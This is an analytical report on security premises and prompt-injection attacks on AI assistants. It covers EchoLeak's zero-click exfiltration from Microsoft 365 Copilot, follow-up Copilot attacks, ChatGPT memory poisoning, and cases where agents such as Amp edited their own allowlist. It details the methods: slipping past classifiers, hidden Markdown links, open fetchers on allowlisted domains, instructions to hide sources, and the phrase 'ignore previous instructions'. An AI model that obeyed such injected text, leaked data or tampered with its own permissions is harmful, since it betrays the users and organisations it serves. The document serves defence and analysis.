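# Finding unexpected attack paths in AI systems that look logically sound

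## What it means to attack a system that looks logically sound

Security analysts study how someone could make a system do things its owners never want it to do. They look for an attack path, the sequence of steps that takes an attacker from what they control to what they want. The path's entry point, such as an inbox that accepts mail from anyone, is called the attack vector. Many attack paths exploit carelessness, such as a server that still has its factory password. Others exploit systems whose designers reasoned carefully, tested what they built and sometimes proved it correct mathematically. Attacks on these systems often succeed because the designers' reasoning, though valid, started from a false assumption.

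### Security claims as inferences

At its simplest, a security claim is an inference that if A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ are all true, the system is safe. Each A is a premise, a statement about the world, the users or the machine. Engineers use the same terms in formal safety arguments. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), the standard ISO/IEC 15026 defines an inference as a step from premises to a conclusion, and confidence in the conclusion depends on both the validity of the step and confidence in each premise. A step is valid if the premises, when true, would guarantee the conclusion, so checking its validity does not show whether the premises are true.

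*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which the developer of an AI model claims to need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the model offline. The developer supports this with three smaller claims about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety argument and running an emergency protocol. All three can be true and the response can still take longer than seven days if a long weekend falls between one activity and the next. Barrett and colleagues therefore add the premise that the activities follow one another without delay, which makes the argument valid and gives reviewers a specific premise to test. The evidence can also depend on unstated assumptions. A successful test of the emergency protocol supports the claim only if the test resembled real conditions, and a finding that staff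 skip the protocol under pressure would undercut the claim.

Small doubts also add up. Barrett and colleagues found that for a seven-component fragment of such an argument, 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). This calculation assumes that the components are independent and all necessary. An argument with several separate lines of support might reach the same overall confidence with less confidence in each part.

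In that example somebody wrote the extra premise down, but usually nobody does. Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008), in *Security Requirements Engineering*, observe that every security proof or argument assumes that the parts of the world it leaves out will do no harm. They describe an executive who works on confidential figures in a spreadsheet. A lock on the office door would protect the figures, and so would a password and encryption. But if the office is not soundproof and the executive uses a program that reads the figures aloud, an attacker in the corridor can hear them even though the lock and the encryption work, because nobody considered sound. Most security analyses also leave out compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run, although Ken Thompson showed in a 1983 lecture how a compiler could plant a secret entrance in the programs it builds.

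The rules computers use to identify themselves to each other over a network have a similar gap. *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols* (2023) points out that descriptions of such protocols usually begin with what the intended parties send each other, and that even corrected versions don't record assumptions about unintended parties. A list of known threats also rests on an unstated assumption, that the list is complete. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety arguments, asks for that assumption to be stated as a claim with its own evidence.

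seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls everything else on a machine), has a written list of premises. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) recounts that its developers verified about 8,700 lines of code with 200,000 lines of proof. Part of that work proved confidentiality, meaning that one program cannot read another's secrets. Spectre, an attack on processors, appeared a few years later. Modern processors predict which way a program will branch and start executing the predicted path, which leaves small timing differences that an attacker can use to infer a secret.

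The seL4 proof remains valid, but it concerns a model of the hardware that omits timing. The project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the premise that the model captures every relevant channel through which information can flow, then adds, "We know this not to be the case." The proof therefore covers only leaks through channels in the model. It also assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code (for one family of processors), 1,200 lines of startup code, and the hardware all work correctly. The project does not consider these assumptions embarrassing, and it has a point, because a short list of premises leaves a reviewer far less to examine than thousands of lines of code. It advises anyone who is worried to examine the assumptions before the proof. Böhme concludes more pessimistically, from seL4 and some two dozen other examples, that people always reason about a model of a system, so an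 attacker can break the real system while everything proved about the model remains true.

### The ant farm

The best-known account of how someone comes to suspect an unwritten premise is a story in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (2008), by the security writer Bruce Schneier. He remembers opening an ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card on which the buyer filled in an address so that the company could mail some. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants "to anyone you tell them to".

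The card's designer had asked how a customer gets ants, and the card is a good answer. Schneier asked who else could get them. The design rests on the inference that if the person who fills in the card gives their own address, ants go only to people who want them. This inference is valid, but nothing about the card makes its premise true. The designer had no reason to notice, because the premise is true for every honest customer.

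Schneier gives two similar cases. SmartWater is a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police. In the other case, a student in a computer-security course at the University of Washington collected a car from a dealership by giving only a last name. The student asked what this implied about the security of everyone else's car, whereas most customers would just enjoy the convenience.

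Schneier uses the term "security mindset" for the habit of thinking about how to make things fail, whereas engineers think about how to make them work. He suspects, from a practitioner's experience rather than measurement, that this mindset is harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. Whether it helps to tell people to think like attackers is disputed.

In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten calls the misdirected ants a harmless failure, meaning that an adversary can cause something odd but not directly damaging. Such failures deserve attention because a clever adversary can combine several of them into a serious one, and because people are bad at judging what is harmless. For example, companies that wanted no answers to their mass emails used to put a made-up sender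 address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered it and began to receive everything sent there, including automatic replies from mail servers that contained the original messages, some with bank account statements and some with information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by thinking hard about what might arrive at the address, or by deciding that directing mail to a stranger's domain was bad practice, whatever the mail contained. Felten prefers the second approach because it works even for people who can't foresee the damage.

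A reader objected under Felten's post that good engineers already think this way, since they too guard against failures they cannot predict. The objection is partly right, but attackers search for failures deliberately rather than meeting them by chance. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the difference with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and so has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would take around 10²²⁹¹ seconds to find one, so ordinary tests will not find the fault. An attacker who understands the program may construct such an input in an afternoon. An engineer who worries about accidents can therefore rely on a premise that is false only in very rare circumstances, but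 that premise offers no protection against someone who can bring those circumstances about.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes the security mindset from what the dialogue calls ordinary paranoia. A programmer worries that an attacker might read the file of users' passwords. Ordinary paranoia leads the programmer to hide the file, then encrypt it, then hide the key somewhere else. All these measures assume that the attacker cannot get at something stored on the machine, and they are less independent than they look, because a trick that reads the file will probably read the key as well. A better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but cannot feasibly be turned back into it. To check a login, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who steals the file still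 has no password to type in, so the argument that the system is safe no longer depends on keeping the file secret. It still depends on other premises, such as the hash having no secret weakness and users not choosing passwords like "password", so the programmer keeps the file hidden as a second line of defence. Having fewer premises is not enough to make an argument better, since, as the dialogue concedes, two true premises are better than one false one.

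### Basic terms

A small system can illustrate the terms that security analysts use. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a tool for recruiters in which a language model scores each applicant's CV against an employer's requirements.

A threat model states what a system's owners want to protect, from whom, and what they assume the attacker can do. The recruiting tool's owners might want to protect the shortlist from applicants, and assume that applicants can write anything they like in a CV but cannot log in to the employer's computers. A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that the owners trust to different degrees. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the line between the public Internet and a private network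 as an example, and each CV crosses that line when an applicant uploads it.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as all the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a security policy. If applicants must not see each other's CVs, the trusted computing base includes the access controls on the database and the operating system underneath.

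A specification is an exact statement of what a program has to do, against which people test it or prove it correct. "List the CVs by score, highest first" is a specification, while "find good candidates" is too vague to be one. An exact specification can still leave out something people want. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* discusses several programs that pad text to a given length and have been proved correct. At least one of them adds too few dashes in front of a Hebrew letter with vowel marks. That program is correct in the sense that it satisfies its specification, but it still has a bug because it doesn't do what people want.

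An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The recruiting tool would become an agent if the employer let it send the interview invitations. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material a language model reads and that the model then follows as an instruction. In David C's example, an applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. If a hidden line made the agent email the other CVs to the applicant, that would be exfiltration, which means moving data to where the attacker can read it.

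### What AI systems add

The recruiting tool depends on the model treating the CV as something to judge and never as something to obey, a premise with no real counterpart in older software. Böhme describes source code as a formal expression of what the programmer intended, so a reviewer can at least compare a program with that intention. A language model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody wrote a line of code telling it how to treat CVs. Its developers learn what it does by testing it, and then have to assume that it will behave the same way on new inputs. That assumption has a poor record. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites results in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded at rates approaching 100% against models with near-perfect scores on prompt-injection benchmarks.

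Agents make the specification uncertain. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can approve them at installation. An agent's task depends on what the user asks for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that someone or something must therefore translate each plain-language request into exact permissions and revise them as the work goes on. Even perfect enforcement doesn't guarantee that the permissions match what the user meant. The paper proposes keeping the model out of the trusted computing base and enforcing the rules from outside the model, much as an operating system treats any program it runs as potentially malicious.

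The other added premise concerns how text reaches the model. Programmers have faced the same underlying problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The solution was the parameterised query, which fixes the structure of the command before the user's text goes in, so the database can never read that text as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that natural language has no such grammar. A language model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one stream of tokens, or word fragments.

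Developers do mark the parts of this stream with tags, such as those for the user, tool output and the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested whether the tags govern what happens inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The classifier's reasoning score for the model's reasoning text was 85% with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. In that last case, the same text's user score was only 2%. The model was identifying the text by its style rather than its tags. In 1,000 attempts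 to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Designers therefore can't rely on the tags as a boundary, because the model has learned them only loosely and nothing enforces them.

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. But putting the developer's text and the user's text in a single stream is a design choice, and *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tested an alternative. It trained two small models, of four and seven billion parameters, to take each text in its own stream. Without any special security training, these models resisted injection better than single-stream versions on nearly every benchmark, though separate streams don't give the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

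### Three questions for every case

For each attack, we can ask which premise the designers took for granted, what made the analyst doubt it, and what the repair changed. The premise may not appear in any document, so we may have to infer it by asking what would have had to be true for the attack to fail. The reason for doubt has sometimes been very ordinary, as with the student at the dealership, who noticed only that getting the car back had been easy.

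The third question matters because repairs that look alike can change the argument in different ways. Hashing the passwords removed a premise. After Spectre, seL4's confidentiality claim holds only for the channels in the model. The employer with the recruiting tool could reject every CV that contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions", which would stop the applicant in David C's example. But applicants could reword the line in endless ways, and the tool would still depend on the model never obeying instructions in a CV.

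## EchoLeak: how one email got company data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found that they could email a company's employee and get some of the company's confidential data back, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked on anything. The attack used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak. Its own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), is useful because it describes the failed attempts as well as the one that worked.

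### The assistant and its safeguards

Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieval-augmented generation. Before the language model writes anything, the system searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's input. The search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, so an answer about how a project is going may draw on a spreadsheet, a chat and last week's email. Only people inside the organisation can ask Copilot questions.

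An outsider can still reach Copilot through email, because the mailbox accepts messages from anyone and Copilot searches the mailbox. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public sources, describes the threat model. The attacker wants internal data and cannot log in or ask Copilot anything, but can send an ordinary text email that gets past the spam filter. The victim uses Copilot now and then for normal work. The result is alarming partly because the attacker can do so little.

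Microsoft had foreseen that someone might email malicious instructions to Copilot, and it had three safeguards against this. A classifier, trained on known examples of prompt injection, screened text before it reached the model. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. A Content Security Policy, which is a rule that a website gives to the browser, listed the domains from which the Copilot page could load images.

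These defenses look sound on paper. Malicious instructions should not reach the model. If some do, the answer should not contain a working link to the attacker's server, and if it contains an image from that server, the browser should block it. Each safeguard backs up the one before it, but each also depends on its own assumption, and Aim Labs worked through these assumptions in order.

### Four false premises

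A typical injected instruction is addressed to a machine, like the line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. Microsoft's classifier relied on malicious text looking like that. Aim Labs wrote an email that never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot, and phrased its instructions as requests to the recipient. Such requests are common in office email, so the classifier had little to distinguish this one from ordinary mail, but the model could follow the instructions even though they were addressed to a person. Ravia adds that a good classifier needs many examples of real injections, which are scarce, and that injections can be about almost any topic, in almost any tone or language. Ravia calls detecting an email like this one "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)".

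Once their instructions had reached Copilot, the researchers needed a way to get data out. They first tried to make Copilot's answer include a link to a server they controlled, with the stolen data in the link's address. Web servers can record every address that visitors request, so a single click would deliver the data. But Copilot's filter removed the link before the user could see it.

However, the filter had a gap. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for adding links, headings and images to plain text. A Markdown link usually has the address immediately after the words that the reader clicks on, but a less common form has a short label there and the address elsewhere in the text, like a footnote. Microsoft's filter caught only the usual form, although the program that displayed the answer recognized both. The premise that the filter recognized every form of link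 was therefore false, and this gap completed the researchers' attack.

The attack still needed the victim to click a link, so the researchers turned to images, which a browser fetches automatically when it displays a page. If an image's address contains the stolen data, the browser sends that data when it requests the image, without any action by the user. This would bypass any defence that relied on employees not clicking strange links. Copilot's filter covered images as well as links, but it missed footnote-style addresses for both. However, the browser did not load the image, because the attacker's domain was not on Microsoft's list of allowed domains.

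The list had about thirty entries, most of them Microsoft's own services. It controlled which servers the browser could contact, but not what those servers did next. So the researchers looked for an approved service that would fetch any web address anyone gave it. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, which has a function for embedding outside content. The browser contacted SharePoint, and SharePoint's server then contacted the attacker's server.

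This version worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site, which few people would do. The researchers then found a Teams function that fetched pages in the same way but required no invitation. Microsoft had approved these domains as safe sources for images, but they were safe only if the services on them would not fetch pages for strangers.

Aim Labs already had one attack that required the victim to click and another that required the victim to accept an invitation. Either was enough to prove that Copilot had a flaw, but Ravia's team kept trying to remove each step the victim still had to take, which led them to the Teams function.

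### Getting the email read

Although EchoLeak is called a "zero-click" attack, the victim still has to ask Copilot a question. Copilot's search then has to return the attacker's email among the results, which would rarely happen if the email had no specific topic.

Search systems of this kind commonly turn each passage of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be treated as a point in space. Passages with similar meanings have points close together, and the system retrieves the passages closest to the question. A short email occupies one point and is close to few questions, so an attacker wants to occupy many points. Ravia calls this tactic "RAG spraying", where RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.

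One way to do this would be to send many copies with random characters added. The researchers tested this on an OpenAI embedding model, where identical texts have a similarity of 1, and found that the similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall as low as 0.7. The phrases "greeting card messages" and "exploring philosophy of science" had a higher similarity with each other. The researchers expected a language model to still be able to read the altered copies. But they did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could not work out which alterations would spread the copies well.

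The researchers used a simpler method, a single long email divided into sections. Each section was presented as a complete guide to something employees ask about, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and contained the same malicious instructions. Search systems often split long documents into pieces and index each piece separately, so one email could occupy many points in the search index. In the researchers' demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics. Ravia does not report how often this happened, so it is hard to estimate how long an attacker would have had to wait for a given employee to trigger the attack.

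The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context, meaning everything in its input at that moment, which could include the conversation so far and any files or messages Copilot had retrieved for the question. The email also asked its recipient never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not mention the email among its sources. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

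### LLM scope violation and the lethal trifecta

Aim Labs coined the term "LLM scope violation" for what the model did. Ravia defines it as an attacker's instructions, from an untrusted source, making a language model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. An email from outside the company should not affect what happens to the company's files. Ravia compares the attack to a program with few permissions getting a program with more permissions to open protected files for it.

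The new term is meant to help people develop a specific defence. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. According to Ravia, naming one subtype, the stack overflow, was extremely important for developing a defence against it. Aim Labs hopes for a similar defence here, one that detects when outside text is being used to get at internal data, instead of trying to recognise malicious text in general.

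Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that the pattern is an old one. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a short commentary that takes its title from Ravia's post, he attributes it to models receiving instructions and data as a single stream. He is right about the cause, but the new term describes something narrower than prompt injection. For example, an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to get it approved has carried out a prompt injection without accessing anyone else's data.

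Willison's own term, the "lethal trifecta", describes the system instead of the attack. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that are dangerous together:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker can influence
- a way to send information out

Copilot had all three, since it could read the company's files, it could read a stranger's email, and its answers could make a browser request an image. None of these is a bug, and companies buy the product mostly for the first two. The trifecta is useful as a test because anyone can apply it to a list of features without knowing Markdown or browser rules. By June 2025 Willison had seen the pattern in more than a dozen products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all of these, usually by blocking the route by which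 data could leave.

### Tracing data from entry to exit

A designer can use the trifecta to recognize that an assistant like Copilot is at risk, but not to find where the weaknesses are. To find them, Reddy and Gujral recommend mapping how data flows through any AI system that handles both internal and external material, and how someone could abuse each flow. They would extend security reviews to the prompts, the retrieval system and the place where the answer appears on screen, because reviewers who look only at the conventional parts of the software would miss most of EchoLeak.

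For Copilot, such a trace would begin wherever an outsider can put text, most obviously the inbox. The email then goes into the search index, and when an employee asks a related question, it enters the model's context alongside the company's private files. The attacker could influence everything the model writes after that, so the designer should treat the answer as untrusted.

The second half of the trace follows the answer outwards, through the link filter to the browser. Displaying text is harmless, but displaying an image sends a request to another computer at an address the answer determines, so data can leave this way. The browser rule limits these requests to approved domains, and Microsoft's designers seem to have stopped there. The trace has to continue until the data can go no further. One more step would have led them to ask whether any approved server forwards requests elsewhere.

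A trace like this would not have found the Teams function by itself. Somebody would still have had to do what Ravia describes as "tedious digging" through the approved services. The trace provides a limited number of specific things to check, such as whether the filter and the display program use the same definition of a link. It is also easy to draw such a trace when the attack is already known. Reddy and Gujral worked about two months after the disclosure and ran no experiments, so their study cannot show that a designer with the same trace would have found the path in 2024.

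Reddy and Gujral's map of the attack helps in judging defences, because they compared eight of them with its steps to show where each one acts. By their reasoning, tagging outside text so that the model treats it as less authoritative would help against the injection, but would not stop data from leaving if the injection succeeded. A stricter browser rule would help stop data from leaving, but would not prevent the injection. They also suggest never using email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, in which case "EchoLeak fails by design". That would keep the attacker's text away from the private data, but the assistant would also ignore some relevant mail.

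### Report, repair and disclosure

Aim Security's team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. The team reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved an entry for it in the public vulnerability catalogue on 9 April (GCVE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025) and attempted a first fix that month. In May, it found more problems related to the flaw. It finished the fix later that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and both companies made the flaw public on 11 June.

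Gruss thought five months was a long time for such a fix and attributed it partly to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia believes that before the fix, administrators could not have prevented the attack by changing any setting available to them.

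Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim Labs knew of no victims. Microsoft was in a good position to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams servers in the final version of the attack.

Aim Security sells protective software for AI systems, and Ravia's account ends by recommending the company's own guardrails against scope violations. Microsoft confirmed the attack and fixed the flaw, so Aim's commercial interest is no reason to doubt that part of the account. It is a reason to be cautious about the guardrails, since Ravia gives no test results for them. Willison is suspicious of guardrail products in general because their vendors tend to advertise that they catch about 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

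### Did the repair remove the cause?

Microsoft (2025) explained its approach in July, a month after the disclosure. It regards prompt injection as an inherent risk of current language models and tries to design its systems so that an injection does no harm even if it succeeds. Some defenses, such as classifiers and carefully worded instructions to the model, only make an attack less likely to succeed. Others are deterministic, meaning that they always stop the particular thing they are designed to stop. Microsoft had used a deterministic defense after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Copilot could leak data through images. It says that it looks for variants of every flaw people report.

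This is a sensible approach, but if the model may obey a stranger, the company's data is safe only if Microsoft has found every route by which data can leave. The repair of EchoLeak also targeted these routes. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming outside material, and reported options to restrict Copilot's external communication in some contexts. These measures close or narrow a route, but the stranger's email and the company's files still end up together in the model's context. The following eighteen months are a fair test of whether Microsoft had found every route.

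Varonis, a security company that also sells data protection, found the next two paths. *Reprompt* concerns Copilot Personal, the consumer version. A link to Copilot's website could include a question, which Copilot ran as soon as the page opened. This was convenient when the user had written the question, but an attacker could send the victim a link that had a genuine Microsoft address and contained the attacker's instructions. One click would run them in the victim's session.

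Copilot had safeguards against leaking data this way. It would not usually fetch a web page without a reason, so the researchers disguised the request as a puzzle about identifying a bird. It could also remove sensitive details from a web address before fetching it, but only for the first request, so the researchers told it to do everything twice and compare the results. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address on the first attempt but included the phrase on the second. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions based on the data it had just received, and this continued even if the victim closed the page. After Microsoft fixed the flaw, Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported that the researchers had extracted a target's name, location and details of events from the chat history.

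Reprompt did not affect the business version, but Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) disclosed a related attack that did. This attack also began with a link that carried instructions, this time to Copilot's search page for businesses. The instructions made Copilot search the victim's email and write what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such output into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while it was still arriving, so it requested the image before the safeguard took effect.

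The researchers still had to get round the browser rule, and they did it using Bing, Microsoft's search engine. When someone searches Bing by image and gives it the address of a picture, Bing's own server fetches the picture. The same assumption about approved domains failed in EchoLeak, in a different service. Bing was on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025, so anyone who checked which services on that list fetch pages for strangers could have found this route. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. Varonis advises security teams to do that check now, and to treat any approved domain that fetches addresses supplied by users as a possible route for leaking data.

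A third Varonis finding, *CoSnitch* (2026), is interesting mainly for how the researchers found it. They asked Copilot Personal how to make a prompt run without any action by the user. Copilot answered that this was impossible and gave technical reasons. They kept asking for the reasons behind each answer until one mentioned an undocumented setting that Microsoft had supposedly disabled. They tried the setting and it worked. The system was designed on the assumption that only the user could start a request to connected services such as Gmail, and the setting made that assumption false. A chatbot's account of its own design is weak evidence, but the researchers needed only a claim specific enough to test. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in August 2026.

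Other researchers found more ways to get data out of Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes one that uses a preview of web content, and Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports one that uses the diagrams Copilot can draw. On 3 December 2026, the original EchoLeak team, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks under the name ReLeak. Like EchoLeak, each began with an unopened email. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the environment where such code runs, but the block failed in this case. Microsoft had fixed all three vulnerabilities by 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks.

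The repairs helped somewhat. None of these accounts describes the Teams function working again, and the attacks that Varonis found needed a click, while EchoLeak had needed none. But ReLeak needed no click either, and it began from the same inbox with the same kind of email. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Gruss had told Goldman in 2025 that fixing the underlying problem would take either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly. Microsoft's researchers have worked on such designs, including one that uses information flow control to restrict what a system may do with data based on where it came from. The repairs to Copilot described here were ad hoc controls, and after each one researchers could still look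 for another way to get data out.

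## Attacks on AI agents, sorted by the security principle each broke

EchoLeak was an attack on one product, and an analyst examining a different agent needs more general questions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* draws them from five principles that engineers had already developed for operating systems and networks. It goes through eleven real attacks on AI agents and records which principles each one broke.

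In the paper's model of a secure agent, the language model proposes actions, such as reading a file or sending a message, and the trusted computing base decides whether to carry them out. The trusted computing base contains a security policy, a set of rules about what the agent may do, and a reference monitor, which checks each proposed action against the policy and permits or rejects it. This design assumes that the security principles hold. If one doesn't, an attacker may be able to get around the policy, change it, or exploit permissions that are too broad.

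### The five principles

Least privilege means that each part of a system has only the permissions it needs for its task. Devin, an agent that writes software, had a tool that made programs on its machine reachable from the Internet so that developers could test them. Devin could also use the tool to publish every file on the machine, which testing doesn't require. A malicious web page contained instructions for Devin to start a server that displayed its entire file system, then use the tool to make that server public.

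Tamper resistance means that an attacker cannot alter the trusted computing base. Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, kept a list of commands it could run without asking the developer. The list was in a settings file that Amp could edit, so an injected instruction could make Amp add the attacker's commands.

Complete mediation means that the reference monitor checks every request. In an attack on the chatbot DeepSeek, a text file contained a script encoded to get past input filters. The chatbot decoded the script, and the victim's browser ran it and sent the attacker the token that kept the victim logged in.

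Secure information flow concerns where data may go after someone has legitimately obtained it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, followed instructions on a GitHub page to open a settings page where the user was logged in, copy the user's personal details, and paste them into the attacker's website. Operator needed to open pages, copy and paste, but the details should never have gone from one site to the other. The principle also covers the opposite direction, in which a stranger's text causes a privileged action, so the paper counts Devin following a web page's instructions as a violation.

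The last principle, which the paper calls "Human Weak Link", is that designers must allow for human mistakes. Users approve requests they don't understand, administrators set permissions too loosely, and programmers leave bugs in the reference monitor. The paper therefore advises against asking users to confirm every page Operator opens, since they may lack the expertise or patience to judge.

An analyst can turn each principle into a question about a new design. The last column shows how many of the eleven attacks broke each principle, according to the paper's table.

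| Principle | Question for a new design | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | What can the agent do that its current task does not require? | 6 |
| Tamper resistance | Can the agent, or text that it reads, change the rules or records that govern it? | 2 |
| Complete mediation | Can any request reach something protected without passing the check? | 3 |
| Secure information flow | Where can this data go next, and whose text can cause an action? | 11 |
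| Human weakness | What happens if someone approves, configures or programs this wrongly? | 2 |

These counts are a poor guide to how common each failure is. Ten of the eleven attacks come from Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, which the paper lists among its authors' affiliations. Rehberger often looks for ways to get data out, which partly explains why every attack broke secure information flow. The paper's text also includes three violations that are missing from its table. Its definition of human weakness covers programmers' bugs, so more than the two attacks counted could qualify. One of those two is an odd fit because it used a web page to trick an agent, rather than a person, into pasting a command into a terminal.

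The Microsoft 365 Copilot attack in the table is one Rehberger published in 2024, in which Copilot hid stolen data in a link that the victim had to click. It is separate from EchoLeak.

### False memories in ChatGPT

In April 2023, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that an attacker could get data out of ChatGPT through the address of an image. OpenAI responded in December with a check called url_safe, which determines whether a link or image is safe to display. But each app had to perform the check, and only the website did. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the iPhone app remained vulnerable, Rehberger warned about this at the time, and OpenAI then released macOS and Android apps with the same gap.

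Meanwhile, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that could store facts about a user for use in later conversations. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a web page could make ChatGPT store false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. On its own, a false memory looks like one of Felten's harmless failures.

A month later, Rehberger combined it with the images. A web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to include an invisible image in its answers, with the conversation in the image's address. Because ChatGPT used the memory in every new conversation, a user who had asked about the page once would keep sending the attacker everything they typed and every answer they received.

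Two premises were false, because the memory contained things the user had not wanted ChatGPT to remember and some apps displayed images without checking them. The paper's table marks this attack as breaking secure information flow and tamper resistance, the latter because a stranger could write to a store that ChatGPT trusted. The text adds least privilege, since the app could contact any server at any time. It does not mention complete mediation, although some apps' failure to check images seems to clearly violate it. An analyst who started from the table would have missed this fault, which Rehberger had been warning about since December.

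In September 2024, OpenAI closed the image route in the macOS app. Web pages could still plant memories, and Rehberger advised users to review theirs regularly. Radware's later *ZombieAgent* describes an attack in which a file the user shared with ChatGPT planted a memory. That memory made ChatGPT carry out the attacker's task before answering any question. In the demonstration, the task was again to leak data.

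Attacks that poison an agent's memory or the documents it searches are hard to test for because they often take effect later. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) identified 284 distinct attacks on agents in a review of 98 sources. Of the 34 that poisoned memory or searched documents, 31 took effect only when the agent later recalled or retrieved the poisoned text. A test that examines one exchange at a time can therefore miss them.

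### A harmless command in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a developer's computer. It normally asks the developer first, which is meant to stop an injected instruction from doing damage. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how Rehberger noticed, during ordinary use, that it ran `whoami`, a command that displays the user's name, without asking. Rehberger searched the program's code for the word and found a list of commands that needed no approval. Rehberger "felt lazy" and asked Claude to work out which of them could do harm. Claude picked out four, including `ping`.

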